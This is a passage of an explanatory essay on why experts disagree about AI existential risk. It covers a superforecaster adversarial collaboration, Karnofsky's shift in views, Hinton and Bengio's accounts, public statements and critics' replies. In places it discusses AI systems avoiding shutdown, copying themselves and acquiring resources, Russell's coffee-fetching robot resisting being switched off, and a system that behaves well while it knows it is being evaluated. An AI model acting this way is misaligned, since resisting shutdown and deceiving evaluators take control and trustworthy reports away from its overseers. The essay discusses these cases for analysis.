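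### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second study in April and May 2023, partly to answer the complaint that participants had not engaged deeply enough. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI took part.

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and only two were domain experts. The study therefore tests whether the argument persuades careful generalists, and it provides little direct evidence about why AI researchers were silent. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

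The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Karnofsky and related material. Participants then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
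|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
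| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small changes in the first two rows had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, not counting one who corrected a typing error, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The sceptics' average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

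In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did itself, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement in their views well. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that it is very hard to kill everyone, and that people would probably learn to control AI systems. They also distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, that nobody knew how to align powerful systems, and that competition would make developers careless.

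Both groups were confident that very capable AI would exist by 2100, so their disagreement was about what would happen next. If four more things had to go wrong before a catastrophe, and each had the same probability given the ones before it, the sceptics' starting forecast would imply a probability of about 18% for each, and the concerned group's about 73%. Rosenberg and colleagues identified disagreements about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

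The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

Part of the gap comes from the study's narrow definition of existential catastrophe. It required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems took permanent control but left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after deciding that such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as the study defined it. A sceptic could therefore accept much of the catastrophe argument and still give a very low forecast. Many sceptics considered even their own forecasts worrying,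 and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The way the organisers chose the sceptics also made persuasion less likely. They picked people who had still given extinction a probability below 1% in the earlier tournament, which excluded anyone the tournament's arguments had persuaded.

### Evidence that would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They considered about 250 possible questions and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which will have an answer by the end of 2030. The question that would do most to reduce disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world.

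The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning whether it happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

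Progress in ordinary AI abilities mattered even less to the sceptics. The median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI systems solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, and at 0.10% if they did not. This is another reason the superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad need not have changed their minds about extinction.

Each group gave a lot of weight to its own peers' opinions. The median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their minds. The median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the same news would leave the median sceptic's at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take it as a sign of new information if people they trust changed their minds.

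This is close to the inference from silence. A superforecaster who sees that no other superforecaster is alarmed takes that as a reason not to be alarmed. But if they are all waiting for the others to become alarmed first, each can infer very little from the others' lack of alarm.

### Why the sceptics didn't move

One explanation is that the catastrophe argument is weak, and that people who spent 80 hours on it could see this. This is a serious possibility, because the sceptics understood the argument and had specific objections. But the concerned group also spent weeks hearing those objections, and hardly anyone in it gave them as a reason for changing a forecast. If failing to persuade opponents shows that an argument is weak, then the objections are weak too.

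People who have already taken a side rarely abandon it. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these projects included experiments designed to settle the dispute, but no such experiment is possible for a forecast about 2100. If, to use invented figures, sceptics like those in the AI study would resist a strong argument 80% of the time and a weak one 95% of the time, their resistance would lower a 50% credence that the argument is strong only to 46%.

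Another explanation is that the two groups began with different priors, the credences they had before considering the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people with the same priors cannot disagree if their final credences and their rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these facts, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. People who still disagree must therefore have different priors, fall short of perfect rationality, or be unsure what the others think.

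Different priors can keep people far apart even if they agree about the evidence. Take evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. It raises a credence from 0.1% to 0.5%, or from 5% to 21%. Moving the median sceptic from 0.1% to the concerned group's 25% would take evidence that is 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few arguments about the future are that strong.

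The participants' answers about METR suggest that the groups differed in more than their priors. The median sceptic's odds of catastrophe would be about ten times higher after a positive finding than after a negative one, while the median concerned participant's would be only 1.13 times higher. These ratios are rough because they combine medians from different people, but the groups evidently disagreed about what the same finding would mean. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be partly reassuring, since it would show that testers could detect dangerous abilities in time.

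The sceptics may also have been waiting for evidence that didn't exist in 2023. They said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would, and AI researchers made similar complaints about the texts in Gates and Burns's study. One demonstration would still leave the median sceptic at 1%, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about the effect of several. Three independent findings, each as strong as the METR one, would raise a credence of 0.1% to about 50%. Real findings would overlap, so their combined effect would be smaller.

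Participants may have been defending opinions they already held. Nobody will know for decades whether a forecast about 2100 was right, so they had little reason to fear embarrassment. The tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people would be.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the sceptics were waiting for evidence, they should change their forecasts when it arrives, by roughly the amount they stated in advance. If METR or a similar group clearly finds the abilities in question and a sceptic stays at 0.1%, a lack of demonstrations was not the reason for the low forecast. If the groups differ only in their priors, they should agree about how strongly each new finding supports the prediction of a catastrophe, even while their final forecasts stay far apart.

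To test whether the catastrophe argument is weak, experimenters could recruit AI researchers who barely know it and have not taken a side, and randomly assign them to spend several days on one of two texts. One text would present the argument and its best criticisms. The other would present an equally polished argument with a known but subtle flaw, along with criticisms of it. If the first group ended up no more convinced than the second, that would be good evidence that the catastrophe argument is weak. If the first group became much more convinced and remained so months later, inattention would better explain AI researchers' earlier silence. The experimenters would need to ask about each premise separately, because someone who comes to accept that AI systems will seek power may still think that people will stop them.

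## First-hand accounts and public statements about AI risk

Holden Karnofsky inferred from experts' silence that there were strong objections to work on AI risk, spent years checking whether he was right, and published an account of why he changed his mind. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers who did the most to develop modern AI, have explained why they did not speak about the danger earlier. Accounts like these can reveal reasons that publication records can't, although people remember their old reasons imperfectly.

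### Karnofsky's inference

Karnofsky first heard the catastrophe argument in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from supporters of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky worked at this small charity, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky thought extremely powerful AI was possible and saw no reason to assume its goals would match human values, but he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalls that the most important fact about the institute seemed to be how few people with relevant expertise endorsed it. He took this as a sign that there were strong arguments against spending money on its concerns, though he didn't know what they were.

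In a blog post for GiveWell, Karnofsky (2010) wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame many people laughed off discussion of them. In notes from an interview with the Singularity Institute's staff, Karnofsky (2011) accepted that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence, but doubted that the institute's work would help. So experts' silence lowered his confidence mainly in the institute and its plans, and less in the claim that AI could be catastrophic.

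Karnofsky also told the staff that he had seen few decisive answers to their arguments, but that this might be because the people best placed to answer were more or less ignoring them. He treated this only as a reason to read little into the lack of rebuttals, but it is an equally good reason to read little into the lack of endorsements, because an expert who ignores an argument publishes neither.

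He also had some better evidence. The people he knew who seemed best placed to evaluate the institute's arguments mostly disagreed with them, for the same reasons he did. If they had thought about the arguments carefully, their private disagreement was stronger evidence than the silence of famous researchers who had not. But they were his own acquaintances, and he didn't record how many there were or what they had read.

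### Tools and agents

By May 2012, Karnofsky thought he had probably identified the experts' unstated objection. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* distinguished between tools and agents. Both work out which action would best achieve an objective. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows its results to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and tricking the driver into taking it would serve no purpose. Karnofsky expected highly capable AI to work like this by default, because nearly all existing software did or easily could. He complained that the institute assumed such a system would be an agent.

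His evidence that AI researchers held this objection was thin. Friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive, none of the institute's supporters had answered the objection to his satisfaction, and it could have explained the researchers' silence. But experts may never have considered an objection that would explain their silence if they held it.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, conceded several of Karnofsky's points. He agreed that the institute generally lacked impressive endorsements, but said that as far as he knew it had not tried very hard to get them. He also agreed that its arguments were often vague, and explained that it had not had the resources to write many of them up.

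An expert who looked into the institute's ideas in 2012 might therefore have found an incomplete argument and moved on. Her silence would have been a fair response to what she had read, but weak evidence about the best version of the argument. But if an argument's advocates still haven't stated it clearly after years of work, this may be because no clear version would hold up.

Muehlhauser's best evidence against Karnofsky's guess was Yudkowsky's list of prominent people who had thought about the problem. Many of them thought the solution was obvious, but they disagreed about what it was. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with AI, while the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted to build AI systems that valued a certain kind of complexity. According to Yudkowsky, neither Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, nor Moshe Looks, who led research on general AI at Google,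 thought tool AI was the obvious answer. If AI researchers had been silent because they shared Karnofsky's objection, somebody on the list should have raised it.

A sceptic could also use this list, because it shows that some experts had thought about the danger and believed they could avoid it. But their ideas of the obvious solution conflicted, so they can't all have been right. An outsider who took their calm as a sign that they had solved the problem would have been combining several incompatible reasons for being calm.

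The experts were not completely silent, either. Muehlhauser pointed out that the leading AI textbook devoted three and a half pages to AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work. In a written exchange with Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Looks as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Few outsiders would have heard that remark. In the earlier model of a field with a shared filter, one open supporter among a hundred experts was enough to change silence from evidence against an argument to slight evidence for it.

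### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation and spoke to a few AI researchers. That June he wrote that he was trying to find out whether the lack of activity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or mere inaction, and that he suspected the second.

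The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and found its message much like the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it received a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that getting AI systems to share human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of those he saw from AI researchers relied on his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

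Karnofsky's account is more useful than most stories about changing one's mind because it describes an expectation that failed. Suppose he had been 80% confident that experts had strong counterarguments. If they did, the book had a 10% chance of a favourable reception, and if they had never looked at the subject, it had a 40% chance. The favourable reception would then have lowered his confidence to 50%.

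The reception may have had other causes, however. Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* that the silence ended in 2014 because Elon Musk tweeted about *Superintelligence* and said that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Celebrity attention can make a weak argument popular too. The reports that the book's points were new to AI researchers were better evidence, because researchers can't have spent years rejecting an argument they had only just heard.

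In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky's team sent representatives, and their reports persuaded him that he had been wrong about the experts' unstated counterarguments. He concluded that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The questions were partly technical and partly social and did not concern any recognisable near-term problem, and no branch of computer science had a natural reason to study them. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and some of the institute's staff.

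He also changed his mind for reasons unrelated to experts' silence. He learned about reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and realised that it might make agents easier to build than tools. He came to think more highly of effective altruists, and the institute had improved its operations. His account doesn't show how much the discovery about experts would have changed his mind on its own.

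### Whether he looked in the right places

Karnofsky relied on friends, a few interviews, published reviews and colleagues' reports from one conference. None of these was a random sample of AI researchers. The conference was about safety, so it probably attracted people who already took the subject seriously. One of his housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, though Karnofsky thought his social circle had only a minor effect on his views.

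Karnofsky was also mistaken if he thought that AI researchers did not share his objection to the argument. When Vael Gates interviewed researchers in 2022, a common objection was that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own. Karnofsky's sources had therefore missed a view that many researchers were ready to express when asked. The interviews don't show that this objection caused the researchers' earlier silence, because they may not have thought of it until Gates described the argument to them.

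According to the staff Karnofsky interviewed in 2011, Tallinn had searched more directly, spending several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He found no one and became a donor. The search is stronger evidence that no good rebuttal existed if many researchers would have known of one. Suppose he spoke to 15 researchers. The chance that none of them would mention a good rebuttal was 3.5% if 20% of researchers knew one, and 74% if 2% did.

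A rebuttal could explain a whole field's silence only if many people in the field knew it, so even a short search that failed to find one could be good evidence against Karnofsky's original hypothesis. It was much weaker evidence against a rebuttal that only a few people had worked out, and it could not have found one that nobody had thought of yet. Tallinn also decided for himself which answers were good, as Karnofsky later did with the reviews of *Superintelligence*, and many of the researchers they found unpersuasive would presumably have disagreed with their judgments.

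Concluding that nobody is an expert also creates a selection problem. If the best guides to a danger are the people who have thought about it longest, an outsider will rely on those who found it alarming enough to study, since those who thought it was silly soon stopped. But AI researchers know more than philosophers about how training shapes a system's behaviour, so their considered opinion on that part of the argument deserves weight, even if they have no special insight into whether society would lose control.

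In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he became less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument is invalid, and more willing to believe that nobody had examined it. He adds that he is not certain he was right to change his mind and still has a good deal of sympathy for people who hold his earlier views.

### Hinton and Bengio on their own silence

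Hinton publicly endorsed one of the argument's main steps in 2015, but an outsider in 2020 would probably still have counted him among the silent experts. In a 2015 article in *The New Yorker*, the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian described asking Hinton, during a break in a meeting at the Royal Society in London, whether people could control an AI. Hinton answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

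In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His own reasons for the change were that large language models seemed to know far more than any person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and that many copies of the same model could share whatever each one learned. These reasons concern how capable AI systems will become and how soon. He already believed in 2015 that a more capable system would be hard to control, so he needed no new argument for that.

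Bengio has said he knew about the argument for years, partly through a student who was worried about it, but thought human-level AI was a long way off. In 2019 he took part in a Facebook debate in which Russell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed about whether AI systems would resist being switched off. He attributes his later change of mind to ChatGPT and thinking about his grandson's future. He has also said he had pushed the subject away because he wanted to feel good about his work.

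Bengio's silence was evidence against starting work early if he reasonably believed that dangerous systems were decades away, but it was hardly evidence of anything if he avoided the argument because it was unpleasant. Both explanations may be true, and he may not know how much each contributed.

Progress in AI can greatly raise a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe without changing her view of how AI that far surpasses people would behave. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives within 30 years. If in 2020 she sees a 10% chance of it arriving in that time, she puts the chance of a resulting catastrophe at 2%. If ChatGPT and its successors convince her that the chance of arrival is 60%, her estimate rises to 12%. She would seem to have finally accepted the argument for catastrophe, although she had changed her mind only about when such AI would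 arrive.

Karnofsky, by contrast, changed his mind between 2012 and 2015, well before systems like ChatGPT existed, mainly because of what he learned about researchers. An outsider who cites all three men as having come to accept the argument is therefore combining evidence about different things.

Hindsight makes all these accounts less reliable. Someone who now believes in a danger will tend to see his past doubts as a failure to face it. If he had become more sceptical instead, he might call the same doubts good judgement. Journalists ask Hinton and Bengio why they took so long, but hardly anyone asks researchers who are still unconvinced why they said nothing in 2015. Some of those researchers may remember considering the argument then and rejecting it.

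### Fear of seeming unserious

Karnofsky reported that researchers were afraid of seeming unserious, but he heard this from friends describing their colleagues. He also grouped researchers who were reluctant to talk, and may have had hidden worries, with those who were uninterested and had none. Hinton's stated reason for leaving Google is first-hand, but he was concerned about how speaking about AI's dangers would affect the company, not what his colleagues would think of him.

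In an online discussion in 2022, a former employee of a large technology company's AI laboratory recalled that raising AI risk with colleagues was a faux pas, even over lunch, because it distracted people from their projects, implied that their work was harmful, and made the speaker sound like a member of an unpopular internet community. The account is anonymous and concerns one laboratory, but it suggests that many colleagues avoided the subject because it was unwelcome, which does not mean they secretly agreed with the argument. The anonymous surveys of AI researchers provide better evidence that some of them had worries they did not express in public.

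If researchers kept quiet to protect their careers, those with secure positions should have spoken first, and this is roughly what happened. Russell was a tenured professor, Bengio and Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Hinton was 75 when he left Google. But journalists are more likely to report what famous people say, so less prominent researchers may have spoken earlier without outsiders hearing about it. LeCun's position was equally secure, and he publicly disagreed with them.

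### Too little scrutiny from either side

If AI researchers were ignoring the argument, most of the work of finding its flaws fell to its supporters. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020) that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, although he still regarded AI safety as a high priority. He thought people should have put more energy into criticising the classic arguments in the years just after the book appeared, and into restating them for modern machine learning.

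Garfinkel remembered effective altruists feeling, a few years earlier, that all the existing criticisms were weak. Many of them, himself included, then became less confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap. He attributed part of this change to criticisms such as a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and saw no clear reason why somebody could not have written it in the mid-2000s.

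This is a serious problem for anyone who relied on Tallinn's or Karnofsky's search. Neither found a convincing rebuttal between 2011 and 2015, but people could already have worked out the objections that later persuaded many of the argument's own supporters. Few had tried to, and critics' failure to publish was as uninformative as supporters'. Those objections do less to weaken the catastrophe argument as stated at the start, which does not require a sudden leap. If AI advances gradually, though, people have more chances to notice a problem and fix it.

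Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the online forum LessWrong, objected that its members had noticed many of the flaws years earlier, linking to his own comments as examples. Garfinkel agreed and said Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had also written good critiques more than a decade before. Another participant doubted that opinions had changed as much as Garfinkel remembered, and thought much of the shift came from newcomers with different views. So some people had scrutinized the argument, but most of those who repeated it had apparently not absorbed the criticisms.

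Garfinkel also thought that effective altruists deferred to one another too much. The participant who doubted his memory of the shift agreed about this, and recalled people analysing at length brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand from a presumed authority. Endorsements based on deference add little evidence beyond the opinion of the person everyone is trusting, as was true of the number theorists' second-hand doubts about Heegner's proof.

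### What the signatories endorsed

Since 2015 thousands of people have signed public statements about advanced AI. An outsider needs to know what they signed before taking a long list of names as proof that experts now accept the catastrophe argument.

After the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial and to ensure that they do what people want. People could sign it without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed, although LeCun later dismissed the danger that the other two came to fear. Karnofsky was right not to treat the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

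In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Signing came much closer to endorsing the argument's conclusion, because nobody could consistently sign while believing that the risk was negligible. But the statement contained no probability and no explanation of how extinction would happen. A biologist worried that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it without believing that AI systems would ever pursue goals of their own.

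In October 2025 another statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Signing it meant endorsing a policy, which doesn't show how likely the signatory thought catastrophe was. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might support the ban, while someone who puts it at 30% might oppose it as unenforceable. Many signatories were politicians, religious leaders and celebrities, so their support doesn't show that experts took up the argument.

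The same care applies to *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026. People may want AI to develop at a more careful pace because they fear cyberattacks, unemployment or the concentration of power, so wanting this does not count as taking up the catastrophe argument unless they also endorse its premises. In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a joint paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Co-authors normally take responsibility for a paper's reasoning as well as its conclusion, so a joint paper can be better evidence of what experts believe than a signature. OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in playing down the danger of their products, but also in making them seem powerful.

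Signature counts also lack a denominator. On *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention that more than 300 AI scientists signed the extinction statement. If 600 AI scientists had seriously considered signing, 300 would be half of them. AI Impacts found nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and 300 would be 1.5% of a group that size. The same list of names could therefore reflect widespread agreement or the view of a small minority.

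An outsider can't tell why an expert didn't sign a public statement about AI risk. The expert may have disagreed, disliked the wording, avoided open letters on principle or never seen the statement, so not signing is as ambiguous as any other silence. Organisers also rarely give people the chance to sign the opposite statement. A list of signatories is best used to show that particular people hold a view. For example, the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI refutes the claim that no leading AI researcher takes that risk seriously.

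### Critics who answered the argument

Some researchers have studied the argument and published their reasons for rejecting it, so a reader can check those reasons.

Yann LeCun has publicly answered arguments about AI risk for years. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said that evolution gave humans and other animals a survival instinct, but engineers don't need to build one into a machine. In the Facebook debate that followed, Stuart Russell replied that even without such an instinct, a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun answered that engineers would add safeguards to the robot's objectives and correct any mistakes they noticed. By the end, they disagreed mostly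 about whether people would find and correct a badly chosen objective in time.

LeCun also argues that current methods will not produce human-level AI. According to the French magazine *Alliancy*, he still held in September 2026 that large language models were not a viable path to it. If he is right, a catastrophe may be further away than many of his colleagues fear. But he expects other methods to succeed eventually, and favours systems that plan how to achieve goals within built-in limits. The catastrophe argument applies to those systems too, so his answer to it depends on whether the limits would work.

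In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that anyone would give an AI system control over something important before it had proved reliable in less important work, where a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail. They describe catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, and prefer policies that would make society more resilient to many kinds of harm.

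This directly answers the argument's claim that developers might miss an unintended goal. The answer is weakest for a system that behaves well in minor jobs because it can tell that people are still deciding whether to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as a problem that engineers can study and solve, while advocates of the argument fear that the most capable systems will be the hardest to test. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several researchers who expect AI to advance very quickly. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem, and that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

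These critics object for different reasons. LeCun points to safeguards and the limits of current methods, Narayanan and Kapoor point to slow adoption, and the researchers Gates interviewed gave further reasons. If most AI researchers had been silent because they shared one decisive rebuttal, that rebuttal should have become prominent soon after *Superintelligence* made the subject famous. The variety fits better with the idea that many researchers worked out their objections only once the argument was hard to ignore, though any of those objections could still be correct.

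Yudkowsky and Soares think the disagreement among AI experts is itself informative. They point out that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, yet Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger. By contrast, they believe practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe. They think experts disagree this much only when a field is immature and its researchers don't understand what they are building. Immaturity is usually reassuring, because engineers can't build a bomb without understanding it. They argue that AI is an exception because companies can keep making systems more capable without knowing how they work.

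This is a reasonable explanation for the disagreement, but it does little to show which side is right. Experts would also disagree if AI were a poorly understood technology that turned out to be easy to control. The Manhattan Project scientists had an easier question, since they knew what a nuclear weapon was for and could calculate its effects, whereas AI researchers are predicting the behavior of systems that nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement does not establish their thesis, and they advise readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves. They also complain that some scientists dismiss the concerns without offering much of a counterargument, which may be true of some scientists but is not true of Narayanan and Kapoor.
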